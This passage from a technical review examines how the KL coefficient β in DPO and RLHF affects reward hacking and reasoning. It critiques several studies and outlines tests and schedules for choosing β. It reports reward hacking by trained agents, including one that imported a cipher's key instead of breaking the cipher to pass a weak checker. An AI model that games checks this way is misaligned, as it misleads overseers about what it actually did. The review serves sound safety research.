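βΔ is more likely. TRL, a widely used library for this kind of training, logs βΔ as its reward margin, and Pollanen calls the quantity "the optimized proxy", which fits because the DPO loss depends on βΔ. The numbers point the same way. AdamW mostly cancels the effect of β on step size, so two runs at very small β should follow nearly the same path and reach a similar Δ. As β doubled from 0.0005 to 0.001, the reported margin rose from 1.4 to 3.1. Δ should have stayed about the same, whereas βΔ should have roughly doubled.

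Dividing by β then gives a Δ of 2,800 nats at β = 0.0005. A similar experiment suggests that a value this large is possible after 200 steps. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B for 180 steps with the same learning rate and LoRA settings. The difference between preferred and rejected answers grew to 14 nats per token, which would come to 2,800 nats over a 200-token answer. However, Yuan's pairs were unusually easy to tell apart, and the per-token difference was less than half as large when Yuan measured it without the numerical compression used in training.

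The roughness plot is harder to reconcile with this reading. Its axis runs from 4 to 10. If those values are average changes in βΔ between steps, then at β = 0.0005 a change of 4 means Δ swung by 8,000 nats from one batch to the next, which is hard to believe. The plot may instead show the total change over a smaller number of logged points. That total would have to be at least as large as the net rise.

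On the βΔ reading, the implied values of Δ are:

| β | Reported margin | Implied Δ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.4 | 2,800 |
| 0.001 | 3.1 | 3,100 |
| 0.004 | 5.8 | 1,450 |
| 0.008 | 7.3 | 913 |
| 0.009 | 5.0 | 556 |
| 0.020 | 5.0 | 250 |
| 0.100 | 8.3 | 83 |

The model trained at β = 0.1 separated the answers about 34 times less than the one trained at 0.0005. Pollanen describes large β as high pressure under which the model sacrifices fragile reasoning to satisfy the preference data. But if Δ is a fair guide to how far a model moved, the models trained at large β moved least, and their negative logic scores may be close to those of the untrained model. A baseline row for the untrained model would settle this.

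The 39% drop in Δ between β = 0.008 and 0.009 is still odd, since β changes by only 12.5% and Δ changes less at most neighbouring steps. But the drop and the fall in roughness are the same event, because Pollanen calculates both from the same training curve, and a smaller rise in the margin leaves less change for roughness to measure. They should not count as separate signs of a transition. Both also rest on a single run at each of the two β values.

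Pollanen suggests that β ≈ 0.01 may be where the gradient of the KL term becomes comparable to that of the preference term. This cannot be right as stated, because the DPO loss has only one term. The optimizer could still cause a threshold, and the usual check is whether the threshold moves with the learning rate. Pollanen varied the learning rate by a factor of 20, but did so in LLaMA-2, where logic stayed negative in all nine runs, so there was no threshold to track.

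Mistral-7B appears only in a side experiment that used different probes, on associative logic, with half as many steps and four times the learning rate. Its score rose by 175% between β = 0.009 and 0.010, which is some evidence that the sensitive region doesn't depend on one exact recipe. But the experiment used one seed, a percentage change can be large just because the starting value is small, and the rise occurred in the interval next to the one where roughness fell.

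### The correlation of −0.91

Across the 13 LLaMA-2 models, the DPO margin and the logic score had a correlation of −0.91. Pollanen compares this to Goodhart's law and warns that a developer who picks the model with the highest margin could pick the worst reasoner.

The correlation is strong, even allowing for the small number of models. But correlation measures how closely points follow a line, not how steep the line is, so we can infer little from it about how much reasoning changed. Pollanen describes LLaMA-2's logic as "frozen" across the same sweep, so the loss of reasoning ability that accompanied a higher margin must have been small. The relation also does not recur elsewhere. In Mistral-7B, the correlation is +0.27.

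If the margin is βΔ, it can rise with β even when Δ falls, so a higher reported margin need not mean that the model learned the preferences better. In Mistral-7B, the reported margin is six times higher at β = 0.1 than at 0.0005, while the implied Δ is 34 times lower. The same might be true of LLaMA-2, in which case its logic score could be *positively* related to Δ. Developers still should not use the margin to choose β, because margins at different values of β are not comparable.

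Pollanen's correlation is across finished models trained at different β, whereas Yuan follows the margin as it grows within a run at fixed β. A negative correlation across models does not imply a decline within a run.

Pollanen also argues that ordinary benchmarks can hide damage to reasoning. In Mistral-7B, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test peaked at β = 0.02, where Pollanen describes the logic scores as "strongly negative". The score in the table is −0.02, which is higher than at nine of the other 12 settings, so the model with the best GSM8K result was also one of the better models on the logic probes. GSM8K accuracy also varied by only about 5 percentage points, apart from a score of zero at β = 0.002 that Pollanen treats as an evaluation failure and excludes.

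### The hysteresis test

Pollanen's main argument for a discontinuity is that training history matters. Pollanen trained Mistral-7B along two paths that both ended at β = 0.01, with five seeds for each. Path A was 200 steps at β = 0.01, and Path B was 200 steps at β = 0.02 followed by another 200 at 0.01.

| Category | Path A | Path B | p-value (paired t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
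| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Sycophancy | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

For logic, a second test that uses only the ranks of the differences gives p = 0.0625. This is the lowest value the test can produce with five pairs, so missing the 0.05 threshold does not count against the result, and it means that Path B was worse for every seed. The size of the effect is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in logic, calculated from the reported statistics, runs from about 0.06 to 0.76. A standard correction for testing three categories would also require p below 0.017, which none of them reaches.

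Even if the difference is real, the test cannot show that the earlier β caused it, because Path B trained for 400 steps and Path A for 200. Extra training alone can harm a DPO model, as it did in many of Rafailov and colleagues' runs. A third group trained at β = 0.01 for 400 steps would have separated the two explanations. If that group had also ended near −0.12, there would be no hysteresis.

The choice of β = 0.02 adds to the doubt. Pollanen interprets the result as lasting harm from a period at high β, much as metal hardens when bent. But the sweep showed little sign of harm after 200 steps at β = 0.02, where the logic score was −0.02, hardly different from the +0.04 at β = 0.01.

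Even true hysteresis would not be enough to show a jump, because unfinished training alone can cause it. Pollanen rightly argues that different final scores at the same β cannot be an artifact of the metric. The scores show that the two groups of models differ, but not that behaviour is discontinuous in β.

### What the design gets right, and the later version

The experiment is still more informative about β than most. Every point in the sweep starts from a fresh copy of the model, so damage at one setting cannot carry over to the next. The grid is dense for this field, with a gap of only 12.5% between 0.008 and 0.009. Separate scores for each ability show that arithmetic stayed flat while format fell, and the breakdown by item shows the weakness of the logic average. Pollanen also released the scripts and the raw results of every run, which should let others check whether the reported margin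 is Δ or βΔ.

Pollanen explicitly makes no claims about universality classes, critical exponents or mechanisms, and describes the paper's physics vocabulary as "an organizing framework, not a thermodynamic assertion". Pollanen also recommends at least three seeds near any peak and concedes that locating a boundary would take a finer grid. But Pollanen's claim that varying β "can produce sharp discontinuities" is stronger than one run at each of 13 points can support.

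The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is retitled *Capability Traps in DPO*, dropping the references to phase transitions and hysteresis. Its summary for general readers keeps two of the main findings: logic ability fell sharply in one model as the preference score rose, and a brief period of aggressive training caused damage that remained after the training became gentler. The summary mentions neither a narrow band of good settings nor a sudden transition.

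The two accounts also differ on which skills suffered lasting damage. The January version reported it for logic and format, and its hysteresis table did not include arithmetic. The summary of *Capability Traps in DPO* lists mathematics and formatting. Formatting is the best supported of these effects because it appears in both accounts. Lasting harm to mathematics would be surprising because arithmetic was the steadiest of Mistral's scores in the original sweep. The absence of logic from the summary suggests that its loss may not have held up in further tests, though it could also have been left out for brevity.

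### Other sweeps of behaviour

Yuan also found evidence that DPO damages some abilities more than others. The study tested Qwen3.5-4B with eight seeds on three tasks involving company filings, after training at β = 0.5 with an extra term that keeps the preferred answers likely. Accuracy at extracting details from a passage changed by −0.55 percentage points, which was not a meaningful change under the planned test. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points at writing commands for software tools and by 30 points at assigning requests to one of five categories. Averaging across the tasks would have hidden this difference, as Pollanen warns.

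In the same experiment, accuracy on the extraction task appeared to drop to 61.6% partway through training. Most of the supposed errors were answers such as "1" where the scoring program accepted only "Item 1". With a rule that accepted both, accuracy was 98.8%. Yuan had fixed that rule before the main runs, so it was not chosen to rescue a disappointing result. A sweep over β could show a similar false drop if one setting changed how the model formats its answers.

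Direct comparisons between values of β are scarcer. Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 to choose a baseline for a method that adjusts β during training. The runs used about 300 preference pairs, 120 steps and one seed. The best setting was 0.2. The model trained with it gave answers to 50 prompts that beat the original model's 92% of the time according to one AI judge and 84% according to another. Chai gives no scores for the other two settings, so readers can't see how the results change with β. Because 0.2 was the largest value tested, a larger one might have done better still.

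Chai's explanation of β also contradicts the method. The explanation is that a high β causes excessive drift from the reference model by amplifying each update. But the controller raises β when the KL distance exceeds its target, which would increase the drift if the explanation were right. The rule makes sense only if a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, as it does at the exact optimum.

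*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) challenges the conventional view that a larger β in DPO keeps the model closer to its reference and so reduces reward hacking in later reinforcement learning. It claims that the damage steadily increases with β. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at β = 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379, then trained each version further by reinforcement learning against three small reward models while measuring its true performance on GSM8K. Their measure of damage rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

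That measure is fragile. Sahoo and colleagues divide the proxy reward and the GSM8K accuracy by their respective starting values, subtract the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward, and add up this gap over training wherever it is positive. A positive gap means that the proxy has improved more than true performance. But the gap was negative for most of the training, and it reached about −3 million in the run with the smallest β.

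A gap that large probably comes from dividing by almost zero. The calculation adds a constant of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to the starting value to avoid dividing by zero. If the model got no answers right in its first evaluation, a later accuracy of 36% would become 3 million after the division. The gap in that run would then be positive only while the model was solving nothing, which could by itself explain why its total damage was the lowest of the three. Since the paper gives no GSM8K accuracy for the separate values of β, it doesn't establish that the larger values made the model worse at mathematics.

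The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the first stage, because the three runs differ in the second stage too, where β multiplies the KL penalty. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation with p < 0.05, but three values fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. The first step of their explanation is that a larger β lowers the model's entropy, but the measured entropies were nearly identical, at 0.81 to 0.82, and in their own proof entropy rises with β.

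Sahoo and colleagues also propose a boundary between safe and dangerous settings, at β = 1.082. They fitted a curve with three parameters to the three results, so it necessarily matches them exactly, as they acknowledge. The boundary is the β at which the curve is 50% higher than at the smallest β. A different percentage would move the boundary, and nothing in the data changes abruptly at 1.082.

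## How to test for a jump and choose a safe setting

An apparent jump in a sweep can come from the score, the random seed, the optimizer or a real jump in the model's behaviour. Telling these apart takes extra measurements, some of which need no new training.

### Continuous scores

Suppose lowering β raises a model's chance of getting each token right from 90% to 99%, and a test accepts an answer only if all 50 of its tokens are right. The pass rate then rises from 0.5% to 61%, but the average log-probability of the right tokens rises by only about 0.1 nats.

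Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023 about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their results, accuracy and exact match jump with scale, while the probability of the right tokens changes smoothly. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some genuine discontinuities could exist.

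Du and colleagues tested the argument in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). On two multiple-choice benchmarks, they measured accuracy, the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a model's predicted probabilities and the right answer. All three began to improve only when pretraining loss fell below a certain level, so using a continuous score does not always remove a threshold. But the change at that threshold could be a kink or a steep slope, and neither is a discontinuity.

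*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reads the original argument as mainly about prediction: a change that looks unpredictable on one score may be predictable on another. This is useful for choosing β because log-odds are linear in λ at the exact optimum. If the log-odds of a flattering answer against an honest one are −8 at λ = 2 and −6 at λ = 3, they reach zero at λ = 6, or β ≈ 0.17. A pass/fail score would have been close to zero at both tested settings and would not have shown that the change was approaching.

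### Seeds and spacing

Some jumps still appear under a different metric. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for these jumps, results from different random seeds can form two clusters. The average over seeds may then change gradually even though no single run falls between the clusters, so a developer should plot every run separately.

Three seeds are too few for this test. If half of all runs near a threshold land in each cluster, three seeds will all land in the same cluster 25% of the time, and five seeds 6% of the time. Two clear clusters rule out a single outcome blurred by noise, but they don't prove a discontinuity in β, because the proportion of runs in each cluster may shift gradually as β changes. A rare exploit that only some runs sample would also produce two clusters, but longer training should then move more runs into the cluster that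 found the exploit.

The next step is to add values of β between the two neighbouring settings whose results differ most. If those settings differ by a factor of two, halving the gap three times on a logarithmic scale leaves neighbours 9% apart, and halving it six times leaves them 1.1% apart. Intermediate results suggest a crossover and rule out any jump larger than the biggest remaining difference between neighbouring results. If every new result matches one side or the other, the change occurs over a range of β narrower than the final spacing.

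Because results vary between seeds, a fine grid needs many training runs. Pollanen reports a drop of 0.22 in Mistral-7B's logic score, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 between seeds. For a difference of that size to be three times its standard error, each setting would need seven seeds, or 14 runs for one pair of points. Sampling-time sweeps, which need no retraining, can help to show where those runs would be most useful.

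### Distance and reward variance

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that models trained with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL distances. Plotting results against measured KL distance instead of β may therefore remove some of the scatter.

If behaviour jumps when plotted against β but follows one smooth curve when plotted against the distance training moved the model, the jump is in how that distance changes with β. Kruzhilov's DPO sweep allows a check, because its models at β = 0.0015 and β = 0.01 ended at similar distances, 0.61 and 0.54 nats per token. If two such models behave alike, an optimizer effect is the more likely explanation for the jump, but if they behave differently, distance alone cannot explain the sweep.

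If no model falls within a certain range of distances from the reference model, a developer can target that range directly by adjusting β during training until the distance settles there. If this works, intermediate policies exist, but behaviour may still jump when β is fixed during training.

Reward variance gives a sharper test. At the exact optimum, the average reward rises with λ at a rate equal to the variance within each prompt, so a large smooth rise has to pass through settings with high variance. A variance peak alone shows only that behaviour is changing fast. In the earlier example of a policy that picks two tokens independently, the average reward rises by 0.1 between β = 0.13 and β = 0.12, but the variance is below 0.001 at both settings, so the rise is about 300 times larger than those variances would allow. A large rise between two low-variance settings, with no high-variance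 setting between them, is therefore good evidence of two separate solutions.

The upper limit on the reward's variance gives another check. For rewards between −1 and 1, the variance is at most 1, so lowering β from 0.20 to 0.19 can raise the average reward by at most 0.26. A larger rise means that at least one of the two models is not at the optimum.

Song and Zhu use a related identity to measure how far training fell short. Take two models that are exactly optimal at λ₁ and λ₂, with average rewards R₁ and R₂. The KL divergences between them, added up in both directions, equal

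(λ₂ − λ₁)(R₂ − R₁)

Suppose β falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so that λ = 1/β rises by 5, and the average reward rises by 0.4. The sum of the two KL divergences between the models, one in each direction, should be 5 × 0.4 = 2 nats. If it is only 0.5 nats, the models differ by as much as we would expect from a change in λ of 1.25 rather than 5. Training was then probably unfinished, and any threshold in the sweep could move if the runs continued.

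### Both directions, other sizes

A test for hysteresis should include a control group, which Pollanen's lacked. One option is to train three groups for 400 steps each. The control group stays at the target β throughout. The second group starts with 200 steps at a higher β and the third with 200 steps at a lower one, then both switch to the target β for the remaining 200. All three should share the same learning-rate schedule, since a rate that decays to zero would preserve any difference produced in the first half.

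If the groups agree at the end, the earlier β had no measurable lasting effect. If they differ, the developer should extend the final stage to 400 and then 800 steps. A difference that keeps shrinking comes from unfinished training, while one that levels off suggests separate solutions or a lasting loss of variety like the one *ReToolSQL* found at β = 0.

Repeating the sweep with longer answers tests whether a steep change would become a true jump as answer length goes to infinity. The range of KL coefficients over which behaviour changes keeps narrowing if the exploit has to fill the whole answer and gains reward with every token, but not if the exploit is a loop that can start and stop within the answer. If the range stays the same width as answers get longer, that is evidence against a jump.

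Theory makes no comparable prediction for model size, so repeating a sweep on other models tests only whether the pattern is general. Song and Zhu ran a limited version of this test. With the same training, the entropy of Qwen3.5-4B's choices fell much as it did in the 9B model. In Gemma-4-E4B, entropy also fell, and the average reward rose from 0.61 to 0.79. Pollanen's logic-positive band did not generalize across models.

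### A fixed coefficient or a target distance

Even a developer who finds no jump has to pick a setting, and the simplest is a constant β. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. They also rescaled the reward model so that its scores for the starting model's text had mean 0 and variance 1. Without that step, a β that works with one reward model is a poor guide to the right β for another.

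For a different task, continuing stories in a given style, they chose a target KL distance and let a controller adjust β. The target was 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. As each continuation had 24 tokens, these come to 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. After each batch, the controller computes

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. With a target of 6 nats and a measured distance of 9, the error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. Doubling β takes 35 such steps, and a run had about 1,950 batches.

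The controller makes runs with different seeds comparable and adapts to the scale of the reward, but it reacts slowly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) shows a PPO run with a controller that started at β = 0.05. The reward began to fall midway because the model had moved so far that the penalty came to dominate. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) tried initial coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4 and added a cruder safeguard, discarding any run that finished with a KL above 20 nats. Runs with a larger KL had tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward.

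If the crossover is narrower than one full step of the controller, as it is for an exploit with a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the distance could swing back and forth around the target. Slow training would damp the swings.

The target also has to be chosen, and a value borrowed from a different optimization method may be far off. If rewards have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues' warning about fixed distances applies too.

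*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), which keeps training a model while it works on a problem, uses a newer method related to the controller. It keeps a fixed KL penalty and weights each sampled attempt by exp(λr) in each update. For each starting point, it raises λ until the KL divergence of the weights from equal weighting reaches a set budget. This stops one lucky attempt from dominating an update. With 64 attempts and a budget of 0.69 nats, a single attempt that outscores 63 equal ones gets about 31% of the weight, however large its lead. The budget applies to each update separately, so the model can still change a lot over many updates.

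### Stopping early

Since a KL penalty can act like early stopping, a developer can instead train with a small β, save checkpoints and keep the best one. But it is hard to tell which checkpoint is best without a gold reward.

Lambert describes one method from a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues, who split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained the language model against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. The second reward model reveals errors peculiar to one half of the data, but not errors the raters made consistently, such as favouring confident answers, because both halves contain the same bias.

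Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate also inflates its score. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured win rates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The highest of the ten will look about 4.6 points better than it is, on average. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on a separate set of prompts removes this bias.

### What published recipes use

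Recent recipes range from β = 0.1 to no penalty. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) found 0.001 best for puzzles in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Training stalled at larger values, and the policy collapsed when β was too small. *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, sets β to zero. Lambert gives the settings for open-instruct, an open training codebase, and for GLM-5 and Kimi.

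| Recipe | Task | β |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Discover at Test Time* | Most applications | 0.1 |
| *Learning to Discover at Test Time* | Algorithm engineering | 0.01 |
| open-instruct | General training code | 0.05 |
| *ReToolSQL* | Database queries | 0.005, then 0.001, then 0 |
| *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* | Number puzzles | 0.001 |
| *Tmax* | Terminal agents | 0 |
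| GLM-5, Kimi K2 to K3 | Agents | No penalty |

These numbers are hard to compare because the recipes use different reward scales and apply the penalty differently. None of the listed values comes from an adaptive controller. Lambert notes that the TRL library removed its adaptive controller in a rewrite.

The November 2026 edition of Lambert's book still calls the KL penalty the most popular way to restrain RLHF. Recipes that omit it mostly train agents that use tools over many turns. In that setting, the training text often comes from a copy of the model that is slightly older than the one being trained, or numerically different from it. Lambert considers drift between these two copies a more pressing problem than drift from the starting model. The newer methods therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the copies.

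*Tmax* shows that dropping the penalty removes some protection against training collapse. Lambert, who worked on the recipe, recalls that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Runs often collapsed after 300 steps. The team made training more stable by using larger groups of answers, higher numerical precision in the model's last layer and more reliable infrastructure. Reducing infrastructure noise alone could allow a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps to train smoothly to 1,000.

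The team also repaired its automatic checkers. A language model judged that 76% of the 14,601 original tasks had checkers weak enough for an agent to pass without finishing the work. The 9B model scored 65.6% on one benchmark after training on the repaired task set, compared with 59.8% after the same training on the unrepaired tasks. Such repairs matter because β cannot change the ratio of cheating to honest answers when both earn the same reward. In a light check, the team still found two clear cases of cheating, including an agent that imported a cipher's secret key instead of breaking the cipher. Both attempts scored zero on the benchmark.

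At β = 0 the objective contains no reference to the starting model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that this can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills. KL divergence from the starting model is still worth measuring, because Lambert cites work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the divergence on the new task's prompts accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

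Much less information is public about closed models. Lambert's examples of current practice come from open recipes and developers that release their weights. They include no KL coefficient for a current flagship model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. OpenAI's values from 2019 are a poor guide to what it uses now.

### Warning signs between checkpoints

A developer who watches a run closely may be able to act before reward hacking spreads. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) tried to predict reward hacking from one checkpoint to the next. The study used small models, about the size of GPT-2, and compared each model's answers to 64 prompts at successive checkpoints, which gave 1,920 transitions. A transition counted as reward hacking if the proxy reward rose while the score from a Claude judge fell.

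The share of such transitions did not vary steadily with β:

| β | Reward-hacking transitions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 of 256 | 14.5% |
| 0.001 | 19 of 256 | 7.4% |
| 0.005 | 1 of 128 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 1 of 128 | 0.8% |
| 0.03 | 12 of 128 | 9.4% |

The rise at β = 0.03 looks like an abrupt change, but Abahana collected existing runs rather than running a controlled sweep. Without repeated seeds, we can't tell whether β caused the rise. At β = 0.001 and 0.03, the average scores at successive checkpoints never showed the pattern of reward hacking, although scores on individual prompts did.

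Abahana then fitted a logistic regression to predict hacking from measurements taken before each transition, such as the proxy reward, the judges' scores, the KL distance and the answer's length. It reached an ROC-AUC of 0.821, which means it gives a random hacking transition a higher risk than a random non-hacking one about 82% of the time.

Hacking was rare, so most alarms were false. The test set had about 576 transitions, of which 38 were hacking. The model flagged about 180 transitions, including 30 of the 38. Reviewing 31% of the transitions would have found 79% of the hacking. Abahana recommends using these flags for triage, not for certifying that a model is safe.

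Even this may overstate how well the method would work on a new run. The training and test sets shared prompts and runs, and 38 of the 64 prompts showed hacking more than once, so the regression could partly have learned which prompts were prone to it. Its weights suggest that it may also have picked up noise in the scores. A high judge score beforehand raised the predicted risk most, and a low proxy reward also raised it. By chance alone, an unusually high judge score tends to fall the next time and an unusually low proxy reward tends to rise, and Abahana defines reward hacking as a fall in judge score combined with a rise in proxy reward. A test on new runs, with several judge scores per answer, would show how much of the signal is real.

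### Slowing down where rewards vary

Another approach is to lower β during training, changing it slowly where the model is most sensitive. *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (Adamczyk, Rojas and Kulkarni, 2026) derives such a schedule from physics. When the temperature of a system changes at a finite speed, the system lags behind its equilibrium, and this lag requires extra energy, called excess work. For slow changes, excess work accumulates at a rate equal to a friction coefficient times the speed squared. For a given duration, the schedule with the least excess work therefore slows down where friction is high, with speed inversely proportional to the square root of the friction coefficient.

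For λ, the friction depends on the reward's variance and on how long its fluctuations last. If successive answers are independent, only the variance matters, and λ should change at a speed inversely proportional to the reward's standard deviation.

As β falls from 1 to 0.1, the one-in-a-million exploit has its crossover between 0.172 and 0.125. A run spends 5% of its time in that range if β falls at a constant rate, 24% if λ rises at a constant rate, and 61% under the variance-guided schedule. The variance-guided schedule would therefore give a developer many more checkpoints at which to notice the exploit and stop.

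But the schedule doesn't prevent the exploit, which still dominates the outputs by the end. Spending longer near the crossover also makes the exploit more likely to emerge during training. The reward variance may give little early warning, because if ordinary answers already have a variance of 1, an exploit that makes up 1% of outputs adds only 0.04.

Adamczyk and colleagues tested the method on a simulated humanoid robot, where it outperformed a standard method of setting the temperature automatically. They did not test language models, and their temperature weights entropy instead of distance from a reference model. The hand-set schedule in *ReToolSQL* follows a similar principle by keeping β highest in the first 40 steps, when entropy would otherwise fall from about 0.40 to 0.10.

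### A safety margin for unseen exploits

The Gibbs formula can also give a lower limit on β before training begins. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 answers from the reference model and finds no exploit. If the exploit's probability were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This falls below 5% when p exceeds about 0.0003, so the developer can be 95% confident that p is smaller.

Suppose also that no exploit scores more than 2 points above the average ordinary answer. Keeping exploits under 1% of outputs means keeping their odds under 1 to 99, or 0.0101. The penalty must therefore satisfy

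0.0003 × exp(2/β) ≤ 0.0101

which gives exp(2/β) ≤ 33.7 and β ≥ 2/3.52 ≈ 0.57. The limit also holds when ordinary answers vary in reward, because the better ones then gain probability too and leave less for the exploit.

A β of 0.57 is large. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) proves that when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the exact optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). At β = 0.57, that factor is only 5.8, so a model that was right half the time would reach 85%, and one that was right 10% of the time would reach 39%. At β = 0.05, both would be right almost always.

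This drawback is unavoidable because the formula applies equally to useful and harmful behaviour. The odds of a rare, useful behaviour with a reward advantage of 2 also rise by a factor of at most 33.7. If the behaviour appears in 1 in 1,000 of the reference model's answers, it will appear in at most about 3% of the trained model's answers.

More samples help slowly, since β depends on the logarithm of their number. A smaller reward advantage helps in direct proportion:

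| Reference samples with no exploit | Lowest β, advantage up to 2 | Lowest β, advantage up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.65 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 0.34 | 0.086 |
| 1 million | 0.25 | 0.062 |
| 1 billion | 0.13 | 0.033 |

To justify β = 0.05 with an advantage of 2, a developer would need about 7 × 10¹⁹ clean samples. Capping the reward takes far less work. The cap has to be just above the scores of good ordinary answers, so that it removes the exploit's advantage without changing the other reward differences. Dividing every reward by four would also lower the required β, but the policy at that lower β would be the same as before.

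All of this assumes that someone would recognise the exploit in a sample. A subtle exploit could be common in the reference model without anybody noticing. The limit also applies only to the average over prompts like those sampled. Suppose the reference model exploits the reward 20% of the time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others. Sampling one answer to each of 10,000 prompts would miss the exploit 14% of the time. At β = 0.57, the exploit would then appear in 89% of answers to the affected prompts, but in less than 0.1% of all answers.

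Real training can also produce more exploits than the exact optimum would, as it did with the shared exploit in Li and colleagues' experiment. Replacing the reference model between rounds has a more predictable effect. Two rounds at β = 0.57 are equivalent to one at 0.285, which could raise an exploit from 0.03% of outputs to 25%. In DPO, the calculation may not apply because β does not directly control distance from the reference model. Unfinished training can err in the safer direction, as it did for Song and Zhu, but it can't be relied on to do so.

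The developer should therefore keep sampling during training, when an exploit is much easier to find. Once an exploit appears in 1% of outputs, a sample of 300 answers from a checkpoint has a 95% chance of containing it.
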